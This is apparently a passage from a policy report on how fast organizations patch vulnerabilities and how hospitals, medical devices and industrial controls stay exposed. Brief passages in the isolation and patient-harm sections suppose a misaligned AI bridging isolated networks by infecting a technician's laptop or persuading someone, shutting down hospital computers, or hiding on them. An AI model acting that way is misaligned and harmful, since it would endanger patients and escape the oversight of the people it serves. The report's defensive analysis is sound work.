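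Part of the decline is due to a heavier workload. The median organization had 16 KEV vulnerabilities to fix in 2025, up from 11. Verizon also examined more than a billion records from one scanning company, which count each place a vulnerability is found as a separate instance. After 28 days, 35 percent of the instances from 2025 were still open, compared with 27 percent the year before. The number of instances grew from about 296 million to 527 million, while the number of organizations barely changed. That works out to roughly 343 million fixes within 28 days in 2025, nearly 60 percent more than the 216 million in 2024, but the number of instances grew even faster.

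Verizon suspects that patching has a natural speed limit, because 60 to 70 percent of vulnerability instances were still open after a week in every year it studied. The PHP figures are evidence against a hard limit, since more than two-thirds of the machines on supported versions had the fix within a week. But PHP2Shell was a famous emergency, and hosting companies did much of the patching. An organization probably can't treat all 16 of its KEV vulnerabilities as emergencies.

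Few vulnerabilities count as fully fixed, partly because every affected machine has to be patched. In Verizon's records, about 9 percent of vulnerability instances looked likely to stay open indefinitely. If each machine independently had a 91 percent chance of eventually being patched, an organization with five affected machines would patch them all 62 percent of the time, while one with 14 would do so 27 percent of the time. A clinic with a few computers could therefore fully fix a larger share of its vulnerabilities than a bank, even if the bank were more likely to patch any given machine.

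These figures combine organizations of all sizes, so they don't show whether small ones are slower. They also come only from organizations whose networks someone scans for vulnerabilities, which probably leaves out many of the trailing-edge ones. A clinic with one part-time IT employee and no scanner may well do worse than Verizon's average, but these data don't show how much worse.

### A formula for the long tail

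The decline in vulnerable machines after a patch comes out can be described roughly by

S(t) = u + (1 − u) × 2^(−t/h)

where S(t) is the share of machines still vulnerable after t days, u is the share that nobody will ever fix, and h is the *half-life*, the number of days it takes to fix half of the machines that will eventually get the patch. As an illustration, take u = 0.15 and borrow Verizon's 43 days for h. After a week 91 percent of the machines are still vulnerable, and after 90 days 35 percent are. It takes 55 days, not 43, to fix half of *all* the machines, because some never get fixed.

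| Share still open | Day 7 | Day 28 | Day 90 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration (u = 0.15, h = 43 days) | 91% | 69% | 35% | 15% |
| Formula fitted to Verizon (u = 0.09, h = 15.5 days) | 76% | 35% | 11% | 9% |
| Verizon's records for 2025 | 60–70% | 35% | not given | 9% |

The illustration shows much slower patching than the organizations in Verizon's data achieved. This is partly because the 43 days end only when a company has fixed its *last* affected machine, by which time it has usually fixed most of the others. Verizon also starts counting when a scanner detects the vulnerability, which may be some time after the patch came out. A half-life of 15.5 days gives the right figure for day 28 but is still too slow in the first week. Machines don't share a single half-life because some update automatically overnight while others need a person to update them, as happened with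 PHP.

Older measurements show a similar pattern. Qualys' *Laws of Vulnerabilities 2.0*, based on 104 million scans from 2008, put the half-life of vulnerabilities at about 30 days. Cyentia's *Patching, Fast and Slow* found that organizations closed half of their vulnerabilities in the first month, but many of the rest stayed open much longer.

The best-documented case is Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that let outsiders read pieces of a server's memory, possibly including passwords. It became public on April 7, 2014. Kudelski Security's *heartbleed lets patch the internet* (2014) reports that daily scans of the whole internet found 1.76 million vulnerable machines on April 10 and 1.47 million on April 13, a drop of 17 percent in three days. At that rate, the number of vulnerable machines would have halved about every 11 days.

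That rate didn't last. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) found that all but five of the 100 most popular websites were safe within 24 hours, and all of the top 500 within 48. Among the top million, progress leveled off after about two weeks, and 3 percent of the sites that used encryption were still vulnerable almost two months after the announcement. The paper estimated that 24 to 55 percent had been vulnerable at the start, so roughly 5 to 13 percent of the affected sites had still not been fixed. Verizon's figure of 9 percent, from more than a decade later, falls in the same range.

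But u depends on the operators as well as the machines. In an experiment involving 150,000 vulnerable machines, Durumeric and colleagues notified some of the operators, and patching was nearly 50 percent higher among those they contacted. So some of the tail consisted of machines whose operators didn't know they had a problem or hadn't got around to fixing it. AI could write thousands of these notifications, but finding out whom to send them to is often harder.

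Nappa and colleagues found that, for programs on ordinary computers, typically no more than 14 percent of vulnerable machines had the patch by the time an exploit came out. The illustration above reaches 14 percent after about 11 days. They also found that programs with automatic updates got patched sooner.

AI could lower the half-life h by speeding up testing and inventory checks, or lower u by finding forgotten machines. In the illustration, halving h cuts the share of machines still vulnerable after 90 days from 35 percent to 20 percent, while halving u cuts it only to 29 percent. After a year, halving u helps more, leaving 8 percent of machines vulnerable compared with 15 percent when h is halved. Lowering u is harder than lowering h when no patch exists for a machine.

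A machine that misses a patch can remain a target for years because attackers keep targeting old flaws. Verizon looked at 991 KEV vulnerabilities with detectable attacks over the previous twelve months and classed nearly half as under persistent attack, with activity on 96 percent of days on average. Four-fifths of those had entered the public vulnerability database before 2024.

### The case for waiting

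Patches can also do damage. On November 17, 2026, an internal network that the NSA uses for classified communications went down. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up" as expected. The NSA said the outage happened during "scheduled routine maintenance," according to Grantham-Philips and colleagues. Both accounts could be true, since people normally install patches during scheduled maintenance. If Clayton is right, patching took down a network at an agency with far more expertise than any small hospital.

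Several other large organizations had outages that month, but the link to security patches is weaker. Microsoft traced its worldwide failure on November 11 partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer. It didn't say what the fix was for, and it said AI agents were not the cause. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers a report that tied the outages to hurried repairs of flaws found by AI. However, McAfee (2026) notes in *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* that the report relied on three anonymous sources. The Trump administration said it had "zero" indication that the outages were linked.

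Whoever is right about the banks, former security officials have warned that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*. Microsoft's case also suggests that more testing wouldn't catch every defect, because one that stays hidden for months would get past most trials on a few machines.

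How long to wait depends on the machine. Suppose a clinic thinks a new patch has a 2 percent chance of knocking out an important system, at a cost of $20,000. Installing it today would cost $400 on average. If some other users install it right away and find most of the problems within a week, the chance might fall to half a percent and the average cost to $100, so waiting saves $300. But if a break-in would cost $500,000, waiting makes sense only when the chance of a break-in through that flaw during the week is below 0.06 percent, or about one in 1,700. A records server that nobody can reach from outside might well meet that condition, but a web server open to the internet probably wouldn't in a week when attackers were scanning for the flaw.

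## Legacy software, medical devices and industrial controls

A hospital may know that its CT scanner runs a vulnerable version of Windows and still have no way to fix it. A water utility may have the same problem with an old pump controller. Reminders won't help in these cases, because the obstacles lie in the equipment. There are several kinds of obstacle, and AI helps with some much more than others.

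### Why a known flaw stays open

In the simplest case, nobody writes patches for the machine anymore. Software makers set a date, known as *end of support*, after which they stop fixing a version, and some makers go out of business before then. According to Galois' *UPGRADE*, which describes the hospital work of the research company Galois, medical devices routinely stay in service for decades, long after the updates stop. Cisco's *A New Operating Model for Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that 40 percent of the most targeted vulnerabilities in 2025 hit systems past end of support. (Cisco sells replacements for such systems. Also, old and new versions of a product can share a flaw, so this doesn't mean that 40 percent of attacks landed on unsupported machines.)

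A maker that still supports a device has to test a fix before sending it out. An infusion pump, for example, delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, and a patch that altered the rate could kill someone. Testing takes time, and a change that affects how the device works may also need review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The FDA tells makers that it usually doesn't need to review a change that only strengthens security. Galois therefore seems to overstate the rules when it writes that they require a slow and expensive approval process before any update to a medical device.

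Some machines can't stop long enough to install an update. Xage's *AI powered cyber attacks are raising the stakes for critical infrastructure security*, which summarizes US government guidance on operational technology, notes that updates may have to wait for a planned shutdown and that in some places even a restart is unacceptable. A town with only one pump controller has no backup while it restarts, except perhaps an operator running the pump by hand.

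Other machines have no room for security software. A controller may have barely enough memory and processing power for its own program, which reads sensors and adjusts valves many times a second. A security tool that made the controller miss a few adjustments could itself cause an accident.

Many industrial controllers also have a weakness that an ordinary patch can't remove, because it is part of their design. Modbus, a 1979 protocol (a set of rules for exchanging messages), is still common in industry. A Modbus command contains little more than the number of a device, a code for the action, an address in the device's memory and the value to put there. It has no field for a password or signature, so the controller can't check who sent it. If address 40 holds a pump's maximum speed, anyone who can get a message to the controller can change that number, and the controller will treat the command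 as if it came from the operator. A version of Modbus that checks the sender came out in 2018, but old controllers generally can't run it. AI that looks for coding errors is little help here, since the code contains no error.

### How long the equipment lasts

Microsoft usually supports a version of Windows for about ten years. Windows 7 came out in 2009 and lost support in January 2020. Windows 10 came out in July 2015 and lost support on October 14, 2025, although businesses can buy up to three more years of patches, and Microsoft supports one edition for specialized equipment until 2032. Of two scanners that appear to run the same Windows 10, one may therefore still receive patches while the other does not.

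Medical hardware often outlasts its software. A 2022 FBI notice said the hardware often stays in use for 10 to 30 years. Guidance summarized by Xage puts the service life of industrial control systems at more than 20 years. If a utility installed a controller in 2015 with a new Windows 10 computer to operate it, the controller could easily still be running in 2035. The utility could replace the computer sooner, but only if the program that operates the controller works on a newer version of Windows.

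The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) reports that British government departments were using at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024, and that the government did not know how vulnerable these were. Infosecurity Magazine's *Scores of Critical UK Government IT Systems Have Major Security Holes* puts the share rated "red" at 28 percent, a little over 60 systems, meaning that trouble was both likely and serious. The real total may well be higher, because the auditors found that departments were bad at keeping track of what they owned. A small town is unlikely to have a better list than these central departments, which have their own security teams, even if several of the teams had more than half of their posts vacant.

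Maintaining old systems also uses money that could pay for replacing them. The British government estimated that nearly half of its £4.7 billion IT spending in 2019 went on keeping legacy systems running, according to Futurescot's *Over 200 legacy systems identified in national audit*.

### What US law requires of new medical devices

Since March 29, 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required companies that apply to sell a new medical device in the United States to show how they will keep it secure. The requirement covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that an attacker might exploit.

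Under the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, a medical device company must submit a plan for finding and addressing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale. It must patch known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle, and critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. It must also give the FDA a *software bill of materials*, a list of the device's software components, including purchased and open-source ones. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2023) gave companies a few months to adjust. From October 1, 2023, the agency could refuse to accept an application that lacked this information.

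The new requirements don't apply to applications submitted before March 29, 2023. A pump model that the FDA cleared in 2021 doesn't have to meet them, and neither do new units of that model, unless the maker has changed the design enough to need a new application. The FDA keeps its older powers over such devices, but the law doesn't require anyone to fix them. It also doesn't set a minimum number of years for makers to provide patches, or require hospitals to install them. FDA's *2026 cybersecurity guidance* (2026) covers some devices that never needed an application, but FDA guidance consists of recommendations.

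So the effect depends on how quickly hospitals replace their equipment. If a device lasts 15 years on average and hospitals replace the stock at a steady rate, they have replaced about a quarter of it since March 2023. If it lasts 30 years, they have replaced about an eighth. The share that section 524B covers must be lower still, because some of the replacements are older models. (The federal pilot in South Carolina should speed this up for some hospitals there.)

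### What AI can do for old equipment

AI may be most useful at first in identifying the devices on a hospital's network. A device's traffic contains clues to what it is, including the maker's prefix in its hardware address, the protocols it uses, and which machines it contacts and how often. An infusion pump that checks for new drug settings every minute produces quite different traffic from a printer. A program trained on enough labeled examples can guess what an unlabeled device is from its traffic alone. Sending the device a few test messages might be quicker, but some old equipment crashes when it receives something unexpected.

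Galois is building a system called 5STARS that also works out how the devices normally behave. It uses *automata learning*, a method that infers a system's states, and what moves it from one to the next, from sequences of messages. If a scanner always gets a patient list from the scheduling server before it sends any images, the resulting model would include that order. Checking a proposed firewall rule against the model could then show that blocking the scheduling server would also stop the images.

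Georgia Tech Research Institute's *Protecting Patients* (2026) describes a related tool that will use small sensors around the network to build an inventory. Three Georgia health systems are taking part in the tests. Neither Galois nor Georgia Tech gives an accuracy figure from a working hospital, the figure a buyer would most want. A tool that listens to network traffic also misses any device that is switched off, and the traffic doesn't show who is responsible for a pump.

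Once the hospital knows what it owns, AI can look for fixes that already exist. Galois has an AI search the web and the hospital's own documents for vulnerability reports and patches, including those for products whose makers have since been sold. The AI then writes instructions for the IT staff. This could save an employee days of searching, but someone still has to go to the device and apply the fix.

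If the source code still exists, AI can help translate it into a safer language. Much old software is written in C or C++, which allow a program to write past the end of the memory it has reserved. An attacker can sometimes use such an error to run commands. Rust, a newer language, prevents most of these errors. But the translated program has to do everything the old one did, including odd behavior that some customers rely on, so much of the work shifts from writing code to testing it. The customer also has to install the new program on the old machine.

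Two cases from 2026 show how long that can take. Agarwal's *AI Sped Discovery, Not Delivery* describes AI-assisted reviews of DCMTK, which handles medical images, and libIEC61850, which carries control messages inside electrical substations. Both are free software libraries that other companies build into their products. Each review took less than a week, and together they found nine vulnerabilities. One of the DCMTK flaws let an outsider read records showing who was due for a scan and when. The worst flaw in libIEC61850 was a memory error of the kind Rust is meant to prevent. In a laboratory, it let an attacker run commands.

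The maintainers of both libraries confirmed the reports and began repairs within a day. The official warning about DCMTK followed seven weeks later, when the project still had no numbered release with the repairs. For libIEC61850, the warning and the repaired release both came 76 days after the first public repairs. Attackers could study the repairs online throughout that time, though neither warning reported any attacks. Each company selling a scanner or substation device then still had to put the repaired library into its product, test it and send it to customers.

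Agarwal concludes that AI shortened every step up to the fix but none of the steps after it. Two cases are a small sample, but there is no obvious reason to think they are unusual. Agarwal wants buyers' contracts to require suppliers to say which products contain a vulnerable component, but small hospitals usually lack the influence to get such terms.

If the source code is lost or belongs to a company that no longer exists, programmers can still alter the machine code, the instructions that the processor runs. They have to work out what the instructions do, find the faulty ones, fit a correction into the available space and show that the rest of the program still behaves as before. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was already working on faster ways to patch old equipment in 2019. DARPA's *Rapidly Patching Legacy Software Vulnerabilities in Mission-Critical Systems* (2019) says that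 such systems last for decades and rarely get the frequent updates that phones do.

The best-known public demonstration of automatic patching was a two-year contest that DARPA ran with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US agency that funds ambitious medical research. ARPA-H announced the winners in *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. The contestants' AI systems found and patched real vulnerabilities, but their task was easier than patching a closed device because they had the source code. Many closed devices also accept only software that carries the maker's digital signature, so even a perfect patch from someone else might not install. Galois warns that a hospital's own patch could also clash with the maker's later updates.

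It may be easier to leave the device unchanged and stop attacks before they reach it. Galois and its partner Kry10 have developed Mitigation Guard, a small box that plugs into the network in front of a vulnerable device and inspects each message. It can drop messages that look malicious, or block a feature the hospital doesn't need. If a scanner has a flaw in a file-transfer service that nobody uses, the box can block all file transfers to it. The flaw is still there, but an attacker on the network can't reach it. This works even if the device's maker has gone out of business, the device can't restart or its memory is full.

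A filter like this is less effective with Modbus, where a malicious command to speed up a pump looks the same as a legitimate one. The filter could accept commands only from the operator's computer and reject speeds outside a range set for safety. But an intruder who took over that computer could still choose a harmful speed within the range or repeatedly switch the pump on and off.

### The UPGRADE program

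ARPA-H's UPGRADE program, announced in May 2024, funds much of this hospital work. According to ARPA-H's *UPGRADE*, health care technology can take over a year to patch at scale, while suppliers who act promptly patch consumer products in days or weeks. Hodson (2026), in *Siemens Healthineers Receives ARPA-H Contract to Boost Cyber Resilience in Healthcare Devices*, gives an average of 491 days for critical updates to hospital equipment. That number comes from a policy proposal by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, so it is probably best to treat it as "more than a year". The 491-day average isn't comparable with Verizon's 43 days, which counts only completed fixes.

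UPGRADE divides the work into four parts. One group of teams builds a platform where hospital staff can see their devices and decide what to fix. A second builds a *digital twin*, a software copy of the hospital's equipment and network, which Healthcare Brew's *A pro explains how to upgrade patch management in healthcare* (2024) calls a kind of "gym". A third develops ways to find vulnerabilities automatically, and a fourth develops defenses against them. If the third group found a flaw in a pump, the fourth would write a patch or filter, and staff could try it on the twin before applying it to the real pump.

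A gym of this sort would be useful to the laboratory with a single server, which has no spare machine to test on. But ARPA-H's *UPGRADE Questions and Answers* says that applicants' twins need not reproduce every device, or any device's physical behavior. A test on the twin might therefore show that a patched pump still receives its orders, but not that it still delivers the drug at the right rate. ARPA-H also gives priority to the manufacturer's patches and settings, with more inventive defenses for the risk that remains. That seems sensible, since the manufacturer can test on real pumps.

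Building the twins is a large job. Northeastern University, which could receive up to $19 million, plans to simulate a whole hospital, with more than 1,500 pieces of equipment in the first 12-month phase. Someone has to create a virtual version of each type of device, often with little help from its maker. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt researchers receive funding for ARPA-H UPGRADE project to protect medical devices* (2026) describes a plan to have large language models do this, using user manuals and public source code. A copy that relies on the manual may well miss undocumented behavior, which is often the source of problems.

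Siemens Healthineers, which makes medical scanners, is working on how to time repairs. Its team will use medical records to simulate how patients and staff move through departments such as imaging, then look for the time when taking a machine out of service would do the least harm. The team can also use the simulation to work out how to reschedule patients.

ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats* lists ten teams and an initial commitment of up to $43 million. Aarno Labs wants to generate repairs automatically and prove mathematically that they are correct. Trail of Bits plans to produce several different remedies for each flaw. Red Balloon Security will help take apart the unusual formats device makers use to package their software. Two other teams are studying how expert hackers think, one partly by collecting biometric data.

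The teams have met for at least two hackathons. At the second, in Nashville, the organizers placed vulnerable devices in simulated networks modeled on small rural, mid-sized and large urban hospitals. The flaws were real ones from medical devices and software, including programs that process images and exchange patient records. Galois reports that its team defended against eight of the nine flaws.

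This result is encouraging, but it covers only nine flaws. If they were a random sample, the result would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 52 percent to more than 99 percent. Somebody had also already found and described these flaws. A harder test would be an unreported flaw on a network full of devices that the team has never seen and that nurses are trying to use.

Hospitals will have to wait for most of this. UPGRADE is a three-year program in two phases, and teams reach the second only if they do well enough in the first. Georgia Tech's first phase began in September 2025, so its project would end in 2028. Brendan Saltaformaggio, who leads the project, says getting the tool into hospitals across the country will require more federal money.

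It is also unclear how much labor the tools will save. ARPA-H (2024) asked for tools that would protect hospitals "without requiring additional personnel or manual effort". Vanderbilt University plans to leave final approval of repairs to people, which seems wise for equipment attached to patients. But a part-time IT employee would then have to review the repairs, and would need to know enough about infusion pumps to tell which ones to reject.

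### Isolation and how long it lasts

Until better tools arrive, isolation is the usual compensating control. For example, a scanner may need to connect only to the image archive, the scheduling server and the maker's remote repair service. If it shares a network with 500 office computers, an intruder on any of them can try to attack it. A firewall that allows only the three necessary connections blocks such attacks, including a worm like WannaCry spreading directly from an office computer to the scanner.

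The three permitted connections remain, though. Doctors' computers have to reach the image archive, so an intruder on one of them can move to the archive and from there try to break into the scanner. The remote repair service is a route in from outside the hospital, and its safety depends partly on a company the hospital doesn't control. People can also carry malware past the firewall on a USB drive or a technician's laptop. This is probably how Stuxnet, a worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site, reached a control network that had no internet connection.

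Many systems that people call isolated are connected to other networks. In 2011 Sean McGurk, who ran the US government's national center for cybersecurity operations, told Congress about hundreds of security assessments in private industry. The assessors had never found a control network that was separate from the company's office network, and on average they found 11 direct connections between the two. This evidence is old, and it concerns links to office networks, not direct links to the internet. But office networks are almost always connected to the internet, so an intruder who gets into one may need only one more step to reach the control network. A recent audit would be useful if it first asked owners whether their equipment was isolated and then checked.

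Isolated systems also tend to become connected over time. For example, a contractor may add a temporary connection to fix something from home, and nobody removes it. If, for illustration, this had a 10 percent chance of happening each year, a system would have about a 35 percent chance of staying isolated for ten years and a 12 percent chance for 20, a normal working life for a controller. A yearly check that found and closed such connections would make a big difference. An ordinary scanner can do much of that checking, and AI could compare each day's traffic with the list of permitted connections and flag anything new.

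The evidence on isolation comes from attacks by humans. A misaligned AI acting only through networks could not carry a USB drive into a pumping station, so complete physical separation might work better against it than against a spy agency. But it could still infect a laptop that a technician later plugs into the equipment, or persuade someone to connect the equipment to a network.

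## Hospitals

A small hospital can own the same model of scanner as a large one but have nobody to put a firewall in front of it. It is hard to say how common this is because small hospitals rarely take part in security surveys.

### Staff, money and tools

The usual baseline is HHS's *Hospital Cyber Resiliency Initiative*, a 2023 study by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). It combines two voluntary surveys with 20 interviews. One of the surveys asked 59 organizations that run hospitals about their security staff, spending and practices:

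| | Small (up to 50 beds) | Medium (51–299 beds) | Large (300 beds or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security staff, middle half of organizations | 1–11 (full range) | 8–43 | 33–101 |
| Average security spending, share of revenue | 0.76% | 0.30% | 0.38% |
| Coverage of recommended practices, by their own account | 80% | 74% | 69% |

Small hospitals appear to be the best defended of the three groups, based on only three or four responses. Two had one or two security workers each, and the other two had 11, which is a lot for a hospital with 50 beds. HHS's guide to choosing a size describes a small organization as one that has no IT professionals on staff or outsources its IT, so these four were hardly typical. Half of the small hospitals also said they used free or consumer email, which is hard to reconcile with 80 percent coverage.

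HHS also talked to small hospitals that had not taken part in the survey. These hospitals knew little about the state of their own defenses and struggled to keep up with new threats. Their profit margins were thin or negative, which left little money for security.

A small hospital can spend a larger share of its revenue on security and still have little to spend. A hospital with $30 million in revenue that spends 0.76 percent of it on security has $228,000 a year, enough for perhaps two employees and some software. A hospital system with $3 billion in revenue that spends 0.38 percent has $11.4 million. HHS found that larger organizations got about the same coverage for a smaller share of revenue, presumably because one security team can monitor many sites.

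The other survey, by CHIME, an association of health IT executives, covered 377 hospitals. It counted an owner of a single hospital as small, so an independent 900-bed teaching hospital would be grouped with a 20-bed rural one. Even so, a smaller share of the small group had a security center running day and night, about 76 percent compared with 87 percent of all the hospitals. HHS could not tell how many of these centers belonged to outside companies.

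The hospitals in the survey reported high adoption of most basic tools. About 98 percent had systems to detect or block intrusions. More than 90 percent used *multi-factor login*, which asks for something besides a password, such as a code from a phone, but it protected only 84 percent of the private connections that staff use to log in from outside. An attacker needs only one login that accepts a password alone, and HHS noted that most successful attacks on hospitals still began with one stolen password.

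Hospitals also need time to act on what their security tools find. About 89 percent of hospitals scanned for vulnerabilities at least every quarter, but only 53 percent had a written plan for dealing with the results. Hospitals told HHS that scan results were easy to get, but that deciding what to fix first and finding people to do it were hard. An AI scanner that finds more flaws would add to the list without helping hospitals prioritize or staff the repairs.

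Some 96 percent of hospitals, whatever their size, said they ran operating systems or other software that had known vulnerabilities and that the maker no longer supported. The question was yes-or-no, so the figure doesn't show how many such machines each hospital had. Several larger hospitals told HHS they were nervous about exchanging data with small rural affiliates because old systems were more common there.

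These figures are modest evidence that small hospitals adopt defenses late. They show a moderate gap among hospitals willing to fill in a long questionnaire. Hospitals with no one to fill it in are probably further behind.

### AI for patients and AI for security

The two surveys date from 2021 and 2022, before most of today's AI tools existed. Newer figures on hospitals and AI mostly concern clinical AI, which helps care for patients or handle paperwork. According to the federal health IT office, 71 percent of US hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic records in 2024, up from 66 percent a year earlier. (Such a program might estimate which patients are likely to get worse overnight.) The share was 86 percent among hospitals that belonged to a larger system and 37 percent among independent ones. *AI use is growing in healthcare* (Taylor, 2026) reports on an Oklahoma researcher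 who also found that rural hospitals were slow to adopt AI. The researcher argues for investment in hospitals that can't afford to evaluate AI and introduce it safely.

These figures don't measure how widely hospitals use AI for defense. Clinical AI can save doctors time or bring in revenue, so hospitals have reasons to buy it that don't apply to an intrusion detector. The HHS office responsible for emergency preparedness also warns that each new AI model that handles patient data gives attackers another target (ASPR, 2026). The health sector published two guides on AI and security in 2026, and both are mainly about securing the AI that hospitals buy rather than using AI to catch intruders.

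There seems to be no national figure for the use of AI defenses by hospital size. The closest measure in the HHS study is coverage by software that responds to an attack automatically, for instance by disconnecting an infected computer. Coverage averaged only 42 percent, and such software can follow fixed rules without any AI. That number is probably out of date, since many security companies have added AI to products that hospitals already use. A hospital might have an AI defense without having decided to buy one, so researchers would have to ask about particular products.

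### What happens to patients

Most health care breaches expose data without closing an emergency room. Health care organizations reported 804 large breaches to HHS in 2025, affecting more than 140 million people, according to Starks. Attacks that disrupt care are much rarer, or at least harder to count. *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022* (Van Alstin, 2026) describes a count that the Health Management Academy compiled from news reports and announcements. The Academy found that some attacks that delayed surgery or diverted ambulances were missing from federal records. Small hospitals get less press coverage, so the count probably misses some attacks on them.

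The best evidence on deaths comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), by the health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay. They linked a database of ransomware attacks on hospitals to claims from Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. They compared changes at the attacked hospitals with changes at others. In the first week of an attack, the number of patients treated fell by about a fifth.

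That drop makes it hard to measure an attack's effect on deaths. If ambulances take the sickest people elsewhere, the attacked hospital's death rate could fall even while its care gets worse. McGlave and colleagues looked at patients who were already in the hospital when the attack began, since the attack could not have influenced who they were. About 3 in 100 hospitalized Medicare patients normally die in the hospital, and this rose to about 4 in 100 during an attack. The economists estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. The estimate leaves out younger patients and people who died because an ambulance had to drive farther.

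One extra death per 100 patients is a large effect, but a small hospital might not notice it. If a hospital has 20 Medicare inpatients when an attack begins, the expected number of extra deaths is 0.2, or one for every five such attacks. Staff at most of these hospitals might know of no one who died because of the attack.

Some of the harm from ransomware occurs at hospitals that were not attacked. In May 2021 ransomware hit Scripps Health, which runs five hospitals in the San Diego area, and disrupted its operations for almost four weeks. Staff worked from paper records, and ambulances took emergency patients to other hospitals. *Healthcare Cybersecurity Needs a Check Up* (Sugden and Fixler, 2024) puts the cost to Scripps at $112 million in repairs and lost revenue.

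Christian Dameff and colleagues (2023) studied two emergency departments near the attacked hospitals that belonged to a different organization. Their computers worked normally throughout. The researchers compared the four weeks before the attack with the four weeks during it:

| At the two neighboring departments | Before | During |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 6,114 | 7,039 |
| Arrivals by ambulance | 1,741 | 2,354 |
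| Patients who left without seeing a doctor | 158 | 360 |
| Median time in the waiting room | 21 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 |

The study covers one city and has no comparison city, so factors other than the attack may have contributed to the changes. The two departments still had 6,704 visits in the four weeks after the attack, which suggests that part of the increase was unrelated to it, perhaps because people were returning to hospitals as the pandemic eased. But that can hardly explain why more than twice as many patients gave up waiting. The increase in stroke cases matters because delayed treatment can leave a patient unable to speak or walk.

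The harm in both studies comes from the loss of the computers, so a misaligned AI that shut them down would harm patients in the same way. However, an AI trying only to stay hidden on a hospital's machines would have good reason to keep everything running.

### Change Healthcare

The attack with the widest effect on American hospitals started at Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. Change passed claims and payments between health care providers and insurers, checking the format of each claim before forwarding it to the right insurer. It also helped pharmacies check patients' coverage and hospitals get approval for procedures. It handled about 15 billion transactions a year.

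On February 12, 2024, criminals used a stolen password to log in to a Change Healthcare remote-access system. UnitedHealth's chief executive later told Congress that the system had no multi-factor authentication. Nine days later the criminals launched ransomware, and UnitedHealth disconnected Change to contain it. The company paid a ransom of about $22 million, but the main services still took weeks to restore, and some took months. *Senate passes healthcare cybersecurity bill* (Greig, 2026) reports that the breach exposed information on 190 million people.

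Hospitals lost their connection to Change at the same moment however good their own security was, and they could not have prevented this by patching their own machines. Having a second company that could process claims, or enough money in the bank to wait, helped. A hospital with $30 million in yearly revenue that billed only through Change would have gone without nearly $600,000 for each week of the outage. Most of that money came later, but a hospital with little cash still had to pay its nurses in the meantime.

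An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2024) said that 74 percent of hospitals nationwide had reported disruptions to patient care "for months." The figure appears to come from a survey by the American Hospital Association (AHA), the hospitals' main lobbying group. The AHA surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals less than three weeks after the attack, so the results couldn't have shown disruptions lasting months. The disruptions included delays in getting approval for treatment, which are serious but quite different from turning away ambulances.

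This case shows that AI defense can also protect places that don't adopt it. If an AI tool had caught the intruder during those nine days, it would have protected thousands of hospitals that didn't use it. But a hospital with every AI tool on the market could still have lost its income when Change went down. The supplier's size didn't guarantee good security, either. UnitedHealth, one of the largest companies in the world, had left out a protection that more than 90 percent of surveyed hospitals used at least somewhere.

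Experts quoted by Geller (2026), in *Experts say healthcare faces cybersecurity crisis*, say the causes of the sector's problems include industry consolidation, regulatory failures and a shortage of money. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, suggests that rules like those for banks may suit large intermediaries such as Change Healthcare, but perhaps not other parts of the health care system. That division seems sensible because regulators could closely inspect a few dozen such companies, but not thousands of hospitals.

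### The rules so far

Much of the US government's specific security advice to hospitals is still optional. In January 2024, HHS published ten basic and ten more advanced performance goals. They include multi-factor login, a list of the hospital's equipment, prompt patching and a plan for responding to attacks. ASPR still described the goals as voluntary in October 2026.

Hospitals must follow the Security Rule under HIPAA, the 1996 law that protects health information, but the rule labels many safeguards "addressable," meaning a hospital can write down why a safeguard isn't reasonable for it and do something else. In January 2025 HHS proposed to end most of that flexibility. Hospitals would have to use multi-factor login and encryption, keep an inventory of their equipment, scan for vulnerabilities every six months and patch critical ones within 15 days, with exceptions for some old devices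 and for flaws that have no patch. The 15-day limit would be demanding, since Verizon found many flaws still open after 28 days.

HHS has since taken the final rule off its current agenda, and it will not arrive before July 2027, according to *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) by the EHR Association, a trade group for companies that make electronic health record software. The group wants HHS to consider starting again with a new proposal, partly because the current one tells hospitals to follow "authoritative sources" on passwords without naming any. It suggests the voluntary practices that HHS developed with the industry, the same ones as in the 2023 study. But HHS last updated the main documents on these practices in 2023, so they would need updating before they could help anyone defend against attackers using the AI of late 2026.

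HHS took almost six years to update the HIPAA Privacy Rule, from the first proposal to completion in November 2026 (Alder, 2026, *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*). At the same pace, the update to the separate Security Rule would be finished in December 2030.

Congress might act sooner. By early October 2026, the Senate had unanimously passed a bill that would make HHS require minimum standards, such as multi-factor login, and give rural providers guidance. House leaders of both parties did not answer Greig's questions about it. The bill will lapse unless the House passes it before the new Congress begins in January 2027. A tougher bill from Senators Mark Warner and Ron Wyden would set mandatory minimum standards for health care providers, insurers and claims processors like Change (Gatz, 2026, *Warner, Wyden Introduce Bill to Strengthen Health Care Cybersecurity*).

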